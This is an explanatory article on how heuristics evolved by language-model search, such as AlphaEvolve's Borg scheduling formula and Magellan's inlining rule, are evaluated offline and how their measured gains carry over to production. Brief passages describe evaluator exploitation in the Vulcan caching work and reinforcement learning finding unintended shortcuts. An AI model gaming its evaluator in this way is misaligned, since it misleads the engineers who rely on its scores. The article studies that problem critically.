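# Heuristics verified offline and their effects in production systems

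## From a test score to a running system

A heuristic is a short rule that makes a decision quickly without guaranteeing the best one. In Google's data centers, a scheduling program called Borg uses a heuristic to rank the machines that have room for each new job. A compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, uses one to decide whether to replace a function call with the function's body. Exact solutions to these problems take too long to compute at production scale, so engineers write heuristics and refine them over years. Even a small refinement can matter when it is fleet-wide, meaning that it runs on all of an operator's machines. Across a fleet the size of Google's, a gain of less than one percent frees a good deal of hardware.

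Language models now write some of these rules. A search program prompts a model for many versions of a heuristic, and a program called the evaluator scores and ranks them during the search. This evaluation is offline, so it uses recorded data, a simulator or test hardware and does not touch live work. Engineers then have to decide whether to run a high-scoring version in production, where real jobs rely on it. That decision depends on how well the score predicts the effect on the live system.

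### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's post *AlphaEvolve* (May 14, 2025) presented a coding agent that does this kind of search with Gemini models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain the procedure in the accompanying white paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve*.

A person starts it by supplying two pieces of code. The seed program is a complete solution, often the heuristic already in production, with comments that mark which parts the model may change. It can be crude: a function that returns a constant is enough. The evaluator takes a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The loop then runs as follows:

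1. The software draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, adds a few others as inspiration, and assembles a prompt that contains their code, their scores and any background the engineers have provided.
2. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent program and gives the text that should replace it.
3. The software applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program. Engineers can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that a faulty candidate fails a small, cheap test and never reaches the expensive ones.
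4. The new program enters the database with its score. The database favors high scorers but also keeps programs that differ from them, since a search that follows only the current leader tends to get stuck.
5. The loop starts again from the enlarged database and continues until the engineers stop it and take the best program.

FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions of model-written samples and an evaluation that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and its users can spend around 100 hours of computing on each one. This is a large part of why it can be applied to production systems, where testing a candidate in a realistic simulator or on actual chips is slow. The search for Borg started from the heuristic then in production, tested candidates in a simulator of Google's data centers fed with historical snapshots, and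 ended with a short formula based on processor and memory capacity.

Apart from the background in the prompt, the evaluator is the search loop's only source of information about the real system. If the evaluator omits a fact about that system, the search does not favor heuristics that account for it.

### Search score, held-out score and deployed effect

A heuristic's performance can be measured in three ways. The search score is the winning candidate's result on the data used to select it. The held-out score is its result on a held-out set, which is test data the search never used. The deployed effect is the difference between how the live system performs with the heuristic and how it would have performed without it. Operators have to estimate this effect because a machine cannot run the old rule and the new one on the same job at the same moment.

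Reports often give one figure without making clear which of the three it is. Novikov and colleagues give an unusually complete account of Google's scheduling result. They describe all three stages, and the figure they publish, 0.7 percent of fleet-wide compute, was measured after deployment. They say these measurements confirmed the simulator's results, but they do not print the simulator's numbers for comparison.

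*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to make programs smaller by writing a new rule for function inlining in the widely used LLVM compiler. Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code, and the rule decides when to do so. On the internal search application used for evaluation, the evolved rule produced a file 5.23 percent smaller than LLVM's own heuristic did, and somewhat smaller still after an automatic tuner set the rule's constants. The researchers then tested the best rule on four snapshots of that application from consecutive months, where it saved between 5.75 and 5.95 percent. On more than ten other production programs, it saved an average of 8.79 percent.

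So a held-out score can be well above the search score. But the effect of deploying a heuristic also depends on what it replaces, and the 8.79 percent saving is relative to LLVM's standard heuristic. Google was already using a neural network for this decision, which saved 8.52 percent on the same programs. Where the network was in use, switching to the evolved rule would make files only about 0.3 percent smaller, though the rule also has the advantage of being 143 lines of ordinary code that engineers can read.

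### Why the search score and the deployed effect differ

Part of the difference comes from selection on noisy scores. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error that averages zero. The search keeps the candidate with the highest score, which tends to have an error in its favor. If 1,000 candidates are all exactly as good as the old rule, and the errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the winner will appear about 3.2 points better on average, but a fresh test would show no gain. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), a comparison of three search strategies, one evaluator drew a single random workload for each evaluation, so the researchers rescored each run's best program before comparing the strategies.

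A deterministic evaluator always gives the same program the same score, which removes the jitter but not the whole problem. The fixed set of test workloads is still a sample, and a candidate that happens to suit it keeps that advantage every time the evaluator runs. Selecting candidates by their scores therefore makes the search score too high on average.

Simulator errors can work for or against a rule: a simulator that leaves out a delay will overrate a rule that causes the delay and underrate one that avoids it. More accurate evaluation also takes longer, and the search repeats it for every candidate. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) warns of this added time and of searches that overfit to the evaluation tool, including its models of the radio channel and the hardware it runs on. The compiler work involved a similar choice between speed and accuracy.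 Earlier training of neural networks for inlining measured separate fragments of a program before the final linking step, while Chen and colleagues measured the finished file, which is slower but is what they wanted to shrink.

A simulator's errors might raise or lower the score of a rule picked at random, but a search selects for high scores, so it tends to find the errors that raise them. The extreme case is evaluator exploitation, in which a rule scores well through a gap in the evaluator instead of doing the task better. This accounted for part of the 3 to 5.1 percent gains in a caching experiment in *Vulcan* (2025).

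Even with a perfect simulator, the workloads used for testing can differ from those met after deployment, which is called distribution shift. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) evolved a rule for scheduling work on spot machines, cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at short notice. Testing candidates on a single pattern of availability produced a rule that did worse on workloads it had not seen, and using more varied recordings reduced the problem. In *Magellan*, the shift was favorable. The neural network also did well on the production programs, which suggests that those programs had more to trim than the search application did.

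Finally, a new heuristic and other parts of the system can affect each other in ways that change the result, which is called an interaction effect. For example, inlining pastes a function's code into the place that calls it. If the program calls that function only once, later stages of the compiler can delete the original, and the file shrinks. A test of the inlining step alone would miss this saving. In a scheduler, each placement changes the room left for the next job, and Borg combines the heuristic's ranking with other objectives. If teams respond to recovered capacity by submitting larger jobs, the heuristic might suit the new mix of jobs better or worse than the old one.

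The relation can be written as a piece of bookkeeping:

deployed effect = search score − selection bias + simulator error + distribution shift + interaction effects

Selection bias is positive on average, while each of the other three corrections can have either sign. A held-out test removes most of the selection bias, and if the held-out data are recent, it also accounts for some of the distribution shift. But if the test runs in the same simulator as the search, it does not correct for the simulator's errors or for any interaction the simulator does not model. A deployed effect equal to the search score does not prove that every correction was small, since two of them may have canceled.

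### What Google has published

Google's claims for AlphaEvolve rest on quite different kinds of evidence. Four come from the white paper and two from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May 7 review of the system's first year. In the table, a kernel is a small program tuned for one operation on a particular chip, and a TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) is Google's own chip for AI work. FlashAttention is a fast method for the attention step in language models. Spanner is a Google database, and its write amplification is the amount of data it physically writes for each unit a user asks it to store.

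| Change | Reported result | Kind of evidence published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg scheduling heuristic | 0.7% of fleet-wide compute recovered, on average | Simulator, unseen test set of recent workloads, then fleet measurements after deployment | Novikov and colleagues |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | 23% average speedup | Run times on real TPUs, with half of the input shapes held out; in production | Novikov and colleagues |
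| FlashAttention kernel | 32% speedup | Offline speed result for one model configuration on GPUs, with correctness checks; no deployment reported | Novikov and colleagues |
| TPU arithmetic circuit | No figure | Verification of correctness and review by TPU designers; integration into an upcoming chip | Novikov and colleagues |
| Spanner storage heuristics | 20% less write amplification | Company statement, no method given | Google DeepMind |
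| Compiler strategies | Software storage footprint smaller by nearly 9% | Company statement, no method given | Google DeepMind |

Only the scheduling row has a published figure that Google explicitly says it measured across its live fleet. The matrix-multiplication kernel is also in production, but Novikov and colleagues give one average speedup for all kernels and no separate figure for the held-out shapes, so the search score can't be separated from the held-out score. They also report a "corresponding" 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time, but don't explain whether they timed whole training runs or calculated it. If a 23 percent kernel speedup saves 1 percent overall, the kernel must take up only around 5 percent of training time.

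The storage figure probably comes from the *Magellan* work. *Magellan*'s average of 8.79 percent fits "nearly 9%", and the May 2026 post thanks three *Magellan* authors, but Google DeepMind does not state the connection. If the figure does come from *Magellan*, it is relative to LLVM's standard heuristic, not to the neural network that Google was using.

Customers' results need the same reading. FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to group orders into picking tours at a warehouse in Poland. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) reports a 10.4 percent improvement in routing efficiency and more than 15,000 fewer kilometers of travel a year. A later trans.info article, *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’*, instead presents the reduction in kilometers as a result of day-to-day operations.

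The 15,000 kilometers saved per year are almost certainly a projection. FM Logistic (2026) dates the integration of AlphaEvolve to early 2026, and Klimowicz and Nawalgaria published the yearly figure on March 26, before a full year of operation had passed, with the qualification "at full operational scale". The evaluator used 60 tours, a little over an hour of warehouse data. Saving 15,000 kilometers at 10.4 percent implies a baseline of roughly 144,000 kilometers a year, so someone had to estimate a year's traffic. The rule runs in production, and the company says it shortened routes there by more than 10 percent, but none of these accounts describes a before-and-after comparison on the warehouse floor.

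### The general release of July 2026

On July 9, 2026, Google opened AlphaEvolve to all Google Cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes a four-step workflow. In Define, the customer provides a seed program and a problem description. Measure means writing the scoring function, and Optimize means running the search. In Apply, the customer deploys the resulting algorithm directly into production.

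Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that Google supplies the language models, the program database and the software that assembles prompts. The customer writes the evaluator and runs it on machines they choose. Google Cloud's guide *Quantify the optimization target* lists four ways to produce a score: a formula applied to the program's output, a speed or load test on the target hardware, a simulation or replay of recorded conditions, and, for programs that produce a predictive model, a test of that model on held-out data. *Evaluator implementation patterns*, also from Google Cloud, recommends giving a large negative score, such as −10,000, to a candidate that fails basic validation.

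The guide recommends keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes, which favors fast approximations, but it also notes that many deployments confirm the best candidates with a slower method. It calls for re-validation on held-out data only for predictive models. The four-step workflow has no separate stage for these checks between Optimize and Apply, so a customer who wants a held-out test or a limited trial has to add one.

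The customer also cannot look up how such trials usually turn out. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* pointed out that every performance figure in the announcement came from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. Google checked its scheduling simulator against its own fleet, and the results agreed. A company with a different simulator and different jobs cannot assume the same agreement and has to check its evaluator against its own live system.

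## Reading a reported gain: Google's scheduling heuristic

Google has published its seven-line scheduling function in full and reports a measured gain of 0.7 percent. Anyone can work out how the function ranks machines. The gain is harder to judge because only Google has the data, so readers have to rely on the company's account of how it got the figure.

### How Borg places a job

Google divides its machines into cells, and one Borg scheduler manages each cell. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, put the median cell at about 10,000 machines. A job consists of one or more tasks that run the same program. Each task requests a certain amount of processor capacity (CPU), memory and other resources, and Borg places it as follows:

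1. The scheduler works through the waiting tasks from high priority to low, taking turns among users at the same priority.
2. It looks for feasible machines, meaning those that meet the task's constraints and have enough available capacity. Capacity that lower-priority tasks are using counts as available, because Borg may stop those tasks to make room.
3. It scores the feasible machines and picks the best. Scoring a whole cell would take too long, so the scheduler examines machines in random order and stops once it has found enough feasible ones.
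4. If the chosen machine is still too full, Borg stops lower-priority tasks there, starting with the lowest, and returns them to the queue.

This design is common. *Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence of filtering and scoring in Kubernetes, a widely used open-source cluster manager, and in Microsoft Azure's virtual machine allocator.

The evolved function performs part of step 3 and is meant to reduce stranded resources. A resource is stranded when a machine has some of it free but no job can use it because the machine has run out of another resource. For example, if a machine has 18 free cores and no free memory, the cores sit idle until a job on that machine finishes.

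Borg's engineers had worked on this problem for years. Verma and colleagues recount that the first scoring method spread work across all machines, which left room for sudden load but broke the free capacity into small pieces. The opposite approach, best fit, fills machines as tightly as possible. It keeps some machines empty for large tasks, but it hurts programs with bursty loads and tasks whose owners underestimated their needs. By 2015 Borg used a hybrid designed to limit stranding, which packed work about 3 to 5 percent more efficiently than best fit. So AlphaEvolve was trying to improve a mature system, where a gain of less than one percent is plausible.

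### The formula

The function that Novikov and colleagues published uses two fractions:

c = CPU the job requires / CPU free on the machine

m = memory the job requires / memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The highest score wins, which here means the score closest to zero. Take a job that needs 2 CPU cores and 8 GB of memory, and four machines that could run it:

| Free CPU | Free memory | c | m | Score | Left after placement |
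|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cores | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 18 cores, 72 GB |
| 4 cores | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 cores, 8 GB |
| 2 cores | 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 | nothing |
| 20 cores | 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.025 | 18 cores, 2 GB |

The last machine scores far below the others. This is useful because putting the job there would leave 18 cores with only 2 GB of memory between them (right-hand column), and few jobs could use those cores.

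The penalty comes from the terms m/c and c/m. The ratio m/c is the job's memory per core divided by the machine's free memory per core. This job needs 4 GB per core and the last machine has 0.5 GB free per core, so m/c is 8 and c/m is 0.125. The sum of a positive number and its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1. The sum of the two terms is therefore smallest when the machine's free capacity has the same proportions as the job. Whether a machine is balanced depends on the job. For a job that needs 2 cores and 1 GB, the machine with 20 cores and 10 GB matches exactly and scores −2.2.

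The other two terms, c and m, measure how much of the free capacity the job would take, so they favor emptier machines. Of the three balanced machines in the table, the one that the job would fill exactly ranks last, even though filling it would strand nothing. By itself, the formula therefore spreads well-matched jobs across the emptier machines, much as Borg's first scoring method did. The preference is weak for small jobs. A job that needs 0.1 cores and 0.4 GB scores −2.01 on the emptiest machine and −2.05 on the one with 4 cores and 16 GB, a gap of 0.04, compared with 0.8 for the larger job. Small jobs are common. Verma and colleagues found that 20 percent of tasks outside the production priority levels requested less than 0.1 cores.

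An emptier machine can also outrank a better-matched one. A machine with 40 cores and 80 GB free has half as much memory per core as the example job needs, yet it scores −2.65 and beats the perfectly matched machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free. But c + m cannot exceed 2 if the job fits in the free capacity, so a machine whose ratio of free memory to free cores differs from the job's by a factor of about 3.7 or more always ranks below a perfectly matched one, however full the matched machine is.

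In production, Borg also weighs other objectives. Verma and colleagues list several, including stopping as few tasks as possible, using machines that already have the task's software, and spreading a job's tasks so that one power failure does not stop them all. The formula's effect depends heavily on how Borg combines these criteria. Kubernetes adds up the scores from its separate criteria. For virtual machines on Borg, *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a strict order in which the scheduler applies one criterion at a time and uses the next only to break ties. Packing is among the last, so that better packing cannot harm the other objectives. Under such an order, the machine that scores −2.2 would be chosen only if it had tied on every earlier criterion. Novikov and colleagues do not explain where their formula enters the ranking or whether Borg applies it to virtual machines.

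### The evidence for 0.7 percent

Novikov and colleagues treated job placement as a packing problem in which machines are bins and jobs are items of known CPU and memory size. An early version of AlphaEvolve searched for heuristics and scored each candidate in the simulator on historical snapshots from across the fleet.

The team tested the winning formula on an unseen set of recent workloads and capacity, where it again did better than the production heuristic. Google then rolled it out to the entire fleet. According to the white paper, measurements after deployment "confirmed the simulator results" and showed that the formula recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the fleet's computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. The formula had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025, so it must have gone live by about May 2024.

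The 0.7 percent is a share of all compute, not of the stranded part. In a cell of 10,000 similar machines, it would equal about 70 machines. If 10 percent of capacity had been stranded beforehand (an invented figure, since Google does not publish the real one), the formula would have cut that to 9.3 percent, which someone could also report as a 7 percent reduction in stranding. Two reported gains can be compared directly only if they use the same kind of percentage. For instance, the 0.7 percent can't be compared directly with the results of Ling and colleagues, who report that a different change to Borg reduced stranded CPU by about 3 percent and stranded memory by about 2 percent.

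Of the three tests, the fleet measurement counts for most, because the other two relied on Google's simulator.

### Why the evidence may have been enough

An engineer reviewing this change before the rollout would have had good reasons to approve it. The code is short enough to understand completely. Its output depends on just two fractions, so one plot can show the score for every combination of job and machine, and Novikov and colleagues print that plot beside the code. The formula uses only the CPU and memory of the job and machine it is scoring, with no record of earlier decisions, so it has little opportunity to exploit a quirk of the evaluator. It also contains no tuned constants that could have been fitted to the test data, although the search did choose its form to suit Google's workloads.

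The formula's role in Borg limits the damage it can do. It ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so it cannot send a job to a machine with too little memory. If it ranks machines badly, the likely result is wasted capacity, and the engineers can restore the old heuristic. Tasks already placed would not move, but the effect of the bad rankings would fade as those tasks finished.

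The results after deployment also support the decision. Google pays for the machines, so it has a strong interest in knowing whether the gain is real. It kept the formula in production for more than a year, which it probably would not have done if operators had traced serious trouble to it.

These points strongly support the view that deploying the formula was reasonable, and fairly strongly support the claim that it saves capacity. They are weaker evidence for the exact figure of 0.7, which depends on a measurement that nobody outside Google can inspect, and they provide little information about what else changed when the formula went live.

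### What "correct by construction" covers

Novikov and colleagues call the scheduling decisions "effectively correct by construction" because the heuristic only ranks machines that Borg has already approved. "Correct" here means that the machine has room for the job and meets its constraints. The feasibility check guarantees this, and AlphaEvolve did not change it. The white paper makes a similar argument for the matrix-multiplication kernel. AlphaEvolve changed how the program divides the matrices into blocks but not the underlying mathematics, so the product should be correct whether or not the program runs faster.

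A valid placement can still be a poor one if, for example, it adds latency. Verma and colleagues estimated that each task added to a machine raised the processor cycles per instruction of its other tasks by about 0.3 percent. Starting a task typically took about 25 seconds, and about 80 percent of that went to installing its software, so Borg favors machines that already have the software. If a packing rule overrode that preference, the placements would all still be valid, but many tasks would start later.

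The argument also does not cover fairness. The formula has no input for a job's priority, its owner or how long it has been waiting, but it affects which gaps remain on which machines, and so which later jobs can start promptly. For example, a job that needs most of a machine could wait longer if smaller jobs have spread across all the machines that were empty.

According to Verma and colleagues, Google deliberately leaves significant headroom in its cells for growth, load spikes, machine failures, hardware upgrades and larger faults such as the loss of a power supply line. The formula has no input for that reserve. If teams fill the recovered capacity with new work, less of it may be free in an emergency, unless the people who plan capacity maintain the reserve separately. Borg's other scoring criteria and Google's planning may well deal with all of these problems, but "correct by construction"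 is no evidence that they still do so as well as before.

### Why Google chose code over reinforcement learning

Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve for scheduling over deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to make decisions by trial and error from a numerical reward. They report that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They publish no results for the reinforcement-learning alternative and do not describe how it was built or trained, so readers cannot assess the performance claim.

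The practical advantages are easier to believe, partly because other scheduling teams describe the same difficulties. Asenov and colleagues at Huawei acknowledge that replacing a scheduler's heuristics with a learned agent could bring impressive gains, but they are concerned about the safety of running one in production. They used reinforcement learning only to set the weights of eight existing scoring functions, and left placement decisions to the ordinary scheduler. In simulation, this improved performance by an average of 33 percent over fixed weights. They also withheld details of the cluster from the learning agent, because reinforcement learning often finds unintended shortcuts in its training environment.

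A seven-line formula needs none of the engineering that Google did to put a learned model inside Borg. The model predicts how long a virtual machine will keep running. Worah and Maas (2025) explain in *Solving virtual machine puzzles* that the usual approach of running a model on its own servers would have created a circular dependency, because Borg would have been scheduling the servers it needed in order to schedule. A failure on those servers could have spread to the scheduler. The team instead compiled the model into Borg's own program, where a prediction takes a median of 9 microseconds, and added a cache because the largest sites needed so many predictions. Ling and colleagues add that they retrain the model periodically on recent data.

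Even though the code is readable, Google still needed the simulator and the fleet measurements to see what a cell looks like after the formula has influenced millions of placements. The arithmetic above shows only how the formula ranks four machines for one job.

### What Google has not published

The white paper covers a long list of applications and gives scheduling about a page. That page leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check the result:

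- A confidence interval. The load on a fleet changes all the time, and a gain of 0.7 percent give or take 0.1 would be much stronger evidence than 0.7 give or take 0.6.
- The comparison group. To know what "would otherwise be stranded", Google had to estimate how the old heuristic would have performed. It could have used cells that kept the old heuristic, the months before the change, or a simulation.
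- The stages of the rollout. The white paper goes straight from the test on unseen data to the entire fleet. Google may have tried the formula in a few cells first, but it does not describe any such trial.
- Side metrics, such as how often Borg stopped tasks to make room, how long jobs waited and how much headroom remained.
- Variation between cells. An average of 0.7 percent could mean that every cell gained 0.7. It would also result if 90 percent of equally large cells gained 0.9 percent and the rest lost 1.1 percent.
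- Any later re-measurement. Workloads and machines change, and so does the rest of Borg.

Less importantly, Google has not published the heuristic that the formula replaced or explained how it combined CPU and memory into a single percentage. It also has not published the simulator's numbers, so "confirmed" could mean that the simulator and production figures nearly matched or only that both showed an improvement.

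The comparison group matters particularly here because Google was making other changes to Borg at the time. Worah and Maas report that NILAS, a scoring method that uses the lifetime predictions to assign virtual machines to physical ones, has been in Google's production data centers since early 2024. AlphaEvolve's formula was live by about May of that year. If Google measured the 0.7 percent by comparing the fleet before and after, some of the change could be due to NILAS or something else. Comparing similar cells with and without the formula would largely avoid this problem, and Google may have done so.

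Google has published considerably more about NILAS. Worah and Maas report that it increased the share of empty machines by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points across pilots and fleet-wide rollouts, and they list gains that were only simulated separately. Since the effect of one Borg change varied fourfold, it is hard to assume that the other change had much the same effect everywhere.

To measure stranding, Ling and colleagues periodically simulate adding a representative mix of virtual machines to the current hosts until nothing more fits, then count the remaining capacity as stranded. A measurement of live machines can therefore include a simulation, because stranding depends on jobs that have not arrived yet. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether they used this method. If they did, the matching figures from the simulator and the fleet would be somewhat less independent than they seem, since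 both would rest on assumptions about future jobs.

Google may have made the missing measurements without publishing them. The NILAS work shows that the company's engineers know how to run pilots and track side effects. But someone deciding whether to deploy a similar heuristic elsewhere can rely only on the published evidence.

### Later reports and independent tests

Google's later publications have added no new measurement. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the 0.7 percent figure in December 2025 and referred readers to the original paper. Google DeepMind's May 2026 review lists gains in storage, compilers and chips, but gives no updated figure for scheduling. When Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius announced the general release that July, their summary of Google's internal gains left out the scheduling result. Companies tend to promote their newest results,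 so these omissions do not imply that the gain had disappeared. However, the only published measurement dates from May 2025 or earlier.

The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares AlphaEvolve's scheduling work with several other projects that test candidates in simulators or similar software. Some of them report trials on real clusters, but AlphaEvolve is the only one of the projects compared to report production deployment.

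No independent test of the formula on public workload data appears to have been published, though such a test would be practical. Lee and Tang (2026), in *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement*, compared placement rules on real data from Microsoft Azure, judging them by the total time that physical machines were in use. *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a language-model search for scheduling rules on recorded requests from Huawei Cloud. Each request specifies CPU and memory, the two resources in Google's formula. The researchers counted how many virtual machines each rule could place within a given capacity, using best fit as the baseline. Google has also released workload data, including a month-long recording of a Borg cell from May 2011.

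Someone could add the formula to a comparison of this kind with a few lines of code. The results would show how it performs against best fit and other public rules, and whether it works well when jobs and machines differ from Google's. The comparison could not reproduce the 0.7 percent, because that figure compares the formula with an unpublished heuristic, inside a scheduler that also optimizes for other objectives.

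## Building an offline test that resembles the live system

Google tested its scheduling heuristic in a simulator, and measurements from its fleet later matched the result. To repeat this, a team needs an offline test whose results carry over to its own system. The methods for building one require different amounts of resources, and each holds fixed some part of the system that a new heuristic might change.

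### Four ways to test offline

Trace replay usually takes fewer resources than other offline tests. An engineer feeds a recorded sequence of jobs to the new heuristic and works out what it would have done with them. A more elaborate simulator runs the production scheduler's own code, with software in place of the machines. A model trained on data from the live system predicts how that system responds to different decisions. Engineers can also run the heuristic on real machines set aside for testing.

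| Method | What it works out afresh | What it holds fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace replay | The heuristic's decisions and which machines fill up | Arrival times, job sizes and durations | Stored records and some computing time |
| Simulator with the real scheduler code | The same, plus the effect of the scheduler's other rules | How machines and programs behave | Upkeep of the simulator, and much more computing time |
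| Learned model | How the recorded quantities respond to decisions | Underlying conditions, such as the capacity of a network | Training data, ideally from a randomized live experiment |
| Real hardware | Actual running times and competition between programs | The test workload, usually at a smaller scale | Machines, and hours for each candidate |

The methods can be combined. For example, Google's engineers have replayed recordings through the real scheduler code.

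Searches driven by language models mostly use simulators, because the code of a real system is often too large for a model to read at once and a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Barbarians at the Gate*). Each search in the paper took a few hours and cost no more than several tens of dollars. But on problems that need a lot of GPU time, a single round of the search can take more than 12 hours.

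Simulators get much of this speed by leaving things out. One of these searches looked for a way to order database transactions so that they finish sooner, and its simulator assumed that every read or write took one unit of time. When the whole batch was known in advance, the search found a method whose schedules took 34 percent less simulated time than those of a leading existing method. Some operations in a real database take far longer than others, so the saving in seconds could be larger or smaller.

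Cheng and colleagues suggest testing first with a rough cost formula, then with increasingly detailed simulators, then with an emulator (real software running on an imitation of the hardware or network), and finally on the real system. That last test can still mislead if it runs on too few machines. Verma and colleagues found that dividing a Borg cell's workload among smaller cells would require significantly more machines, because small cells fragment their capacity more. A heuristic that reduces stranding on a test cluster of 100 machines might therefore have a larger or smaller benefit in a cell of 10,000.

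### How Google tested changes to Borg

In 2015, Verma and colleagues described a Borg simulator called Fauxmaster. The Borgmaster, the program that controls each cell, saves its state as periodic snapshots and a log of changes. Fauxmaster reads these files and runs a complete copy of the Borgmaster's production code, while simulated machines replay the recorded responses. Engineers used it to step through past failures, work out how many more jobs of a given type would fit, and check whether a new configuration would evict important jobs.

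Testing a scoring heuristic with the production code is especially useful because a simplified scheduler might give the heuristic more influence than it has in production.

To compare scheduling rules, Verma and colleagues used a method called cell compaction, which asks how few machines a cell's workload could fit on:

1. Load a snapshot of a real cell, including its machines, its tasks and their constraints.
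2. Remove machines at random, which keeps the mix of machine types roughly the same.
3. Pack the whole workload again from scratch, using the rule under test.
4. Continue until the workload no longer fits, and note the smallest cell that could hold it.
5. Repeat the trial 11 times with different random numbers and take the 90th percentile of the sizes, because an administrator would want to be reasonably sure that the work fits.

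They applied this to 15 cells, each with at least 5,000 machines, as they stood at 2 p.m. on October 1, 2014. Up to 0.2 percent of tasks could stay unplaced if only a handful of machines suited them. The result is easy to convert into money because a better rule needs fewer machines for the same work. For instance, they found that putting production and other jobs in separate cells would take 20 to 30 percent more machines in the median cell.

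Cell compaction packs the workload from a single moment. Verma and colleagues chose not to replay long recordings, partly because many Borg programs run indefinitely, so they have no completion time to compare. They also doubted that the results would differ much and were concerned about the computing power required, since their experiments were using 200,000 processor cores at one point.

A live scheduler normally puts each new job into the gaps that earlier decisions left, so a rule that packs one snapshot well could still leave a cell more fragmented after several weeks. To test for this gradual fragmentation offline, a simulation has to replay job arrivals and departures over time. AlphaEvolve's search used historical snapshots, which makes the later fleet measurement more important.

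### The main assumption of trace replay

Replay uses the recorded inputs as if the new heuristic would not have changed them. Suppose a job took 10 minutes on a machine where other programs competed with it for the processor. The new heuristic would put it on a less busy machine, where it would take 8 minutes. The replay still uses the recorded 10 minutes, so it keeps the job's cores busy for two minutes too long and makes the new heuristic look worse than it is.

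The error can also go the other way. If a job took 8 minutes on a quiet machine and the new heuristic moves it to a crowded one, the replay still ends it after 8 minutes. Replay with fixed durations therefore tends to favor heuristics that pack jobs tightly.

Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, call this the exogenous trace assumption, where "exogenous" means that the trace comes from outside and the new rule cannot affect it. Their model of a live system has two steps:

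trace = F(decision, hidden conditions)

next state = G(current state, trace, decision)

In the example, the decision is where to place the job, the hidden condition is how much work the job contains, and the trace is how long the job takes. The state is the list of jobs on each machine. Ordinary replay skips the first step and treats the trace as a constant.

Verma and colleagues measured processor cycles per instruction for about 12,000 production tasks on Borg over a week, and their results give an idea of how large this error could be there. If this figure doubles, a program limited by the processor takes twice as long. Performance was about 3 percent worse in cells shared by many kinds of program than in dedicated ones. At that rate, the 10-minute job would take about 9.7 minutes in a dedicated cell.

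Different programs run in the two kinds of cell, so the Borg paper also compares the speed of Borg's own agent, which runs on every machine. The agent ran 1.19 times as fast in the dedicated cells, which would shorten the job to 8.4 minutes, although according to the paper this comparison gives too much weight to lightly loaded machines. A difference of two minutes is therefore unusually large. A new packing rule would also change crowding much less than a move to a dedicated cell would, but an error of a few tenths of a percent still matters when the expected gain is only 0.7 percent.

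Arrival times can also depend on the scheduler. If an engineer waits for each job's result before submitting the next, a faster scheduler leads them to submit the next job sooner, but a replay still submits it at its original time. Verma and colleagues cite the difficulty of modeling such patterns as another reason to test on snapshots instead of long recordings.

### Simulated and live results in video streaming

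Video streaming provides some of the clearest public evidence on how simulated results carry over to live systems. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks a few seconds long and stores each chunk at several quality levels. An algorithm picks the level for the next chunk. If the chunk at that level is too large for the connection, the viewer's device runs out of downloaded video and playback stalls.

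Researchers had developed increasingly sophisticated algorithms for this choice, largely using recordings of network speed. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested them on the public with Puffer, a free website that streamed live television. Puffer assigned each visit to an algorithm at random, without telling the viewer which one. The main trial ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing. Picture quality here is similarity to the original picture, measured in decibels, where higher is better.

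| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on how much video the viewer has stored | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC-HM | Plans several chunks ahead from recent network speed | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
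| Fugu | Plans ahead, using a neural network trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

The Pensieve paper reported benefits of 12 to 25 percent over earlier methods. On Puffer, Pensieve delivered lower picture quality than the simple rule. Its stall time was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Only 4 percent of streams stalled, so even with at least two and a half years of viewing per algorithm, the 95 percent confidence intervals on stall time extended 13 to 21 percent on either side of the average.

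This comparison is a little unfair to Pensieve. It optimized for a high data rate, while the other algorithms optimized directly for picture quality and had the quality of each version in advance. Yan and colleagues accept that a version of Pensieve with the same information might do better. They also retrained one of the algorithms on speeds recorded on Puffer and got similar results, so more representative recordings did not solve the problem in that case.

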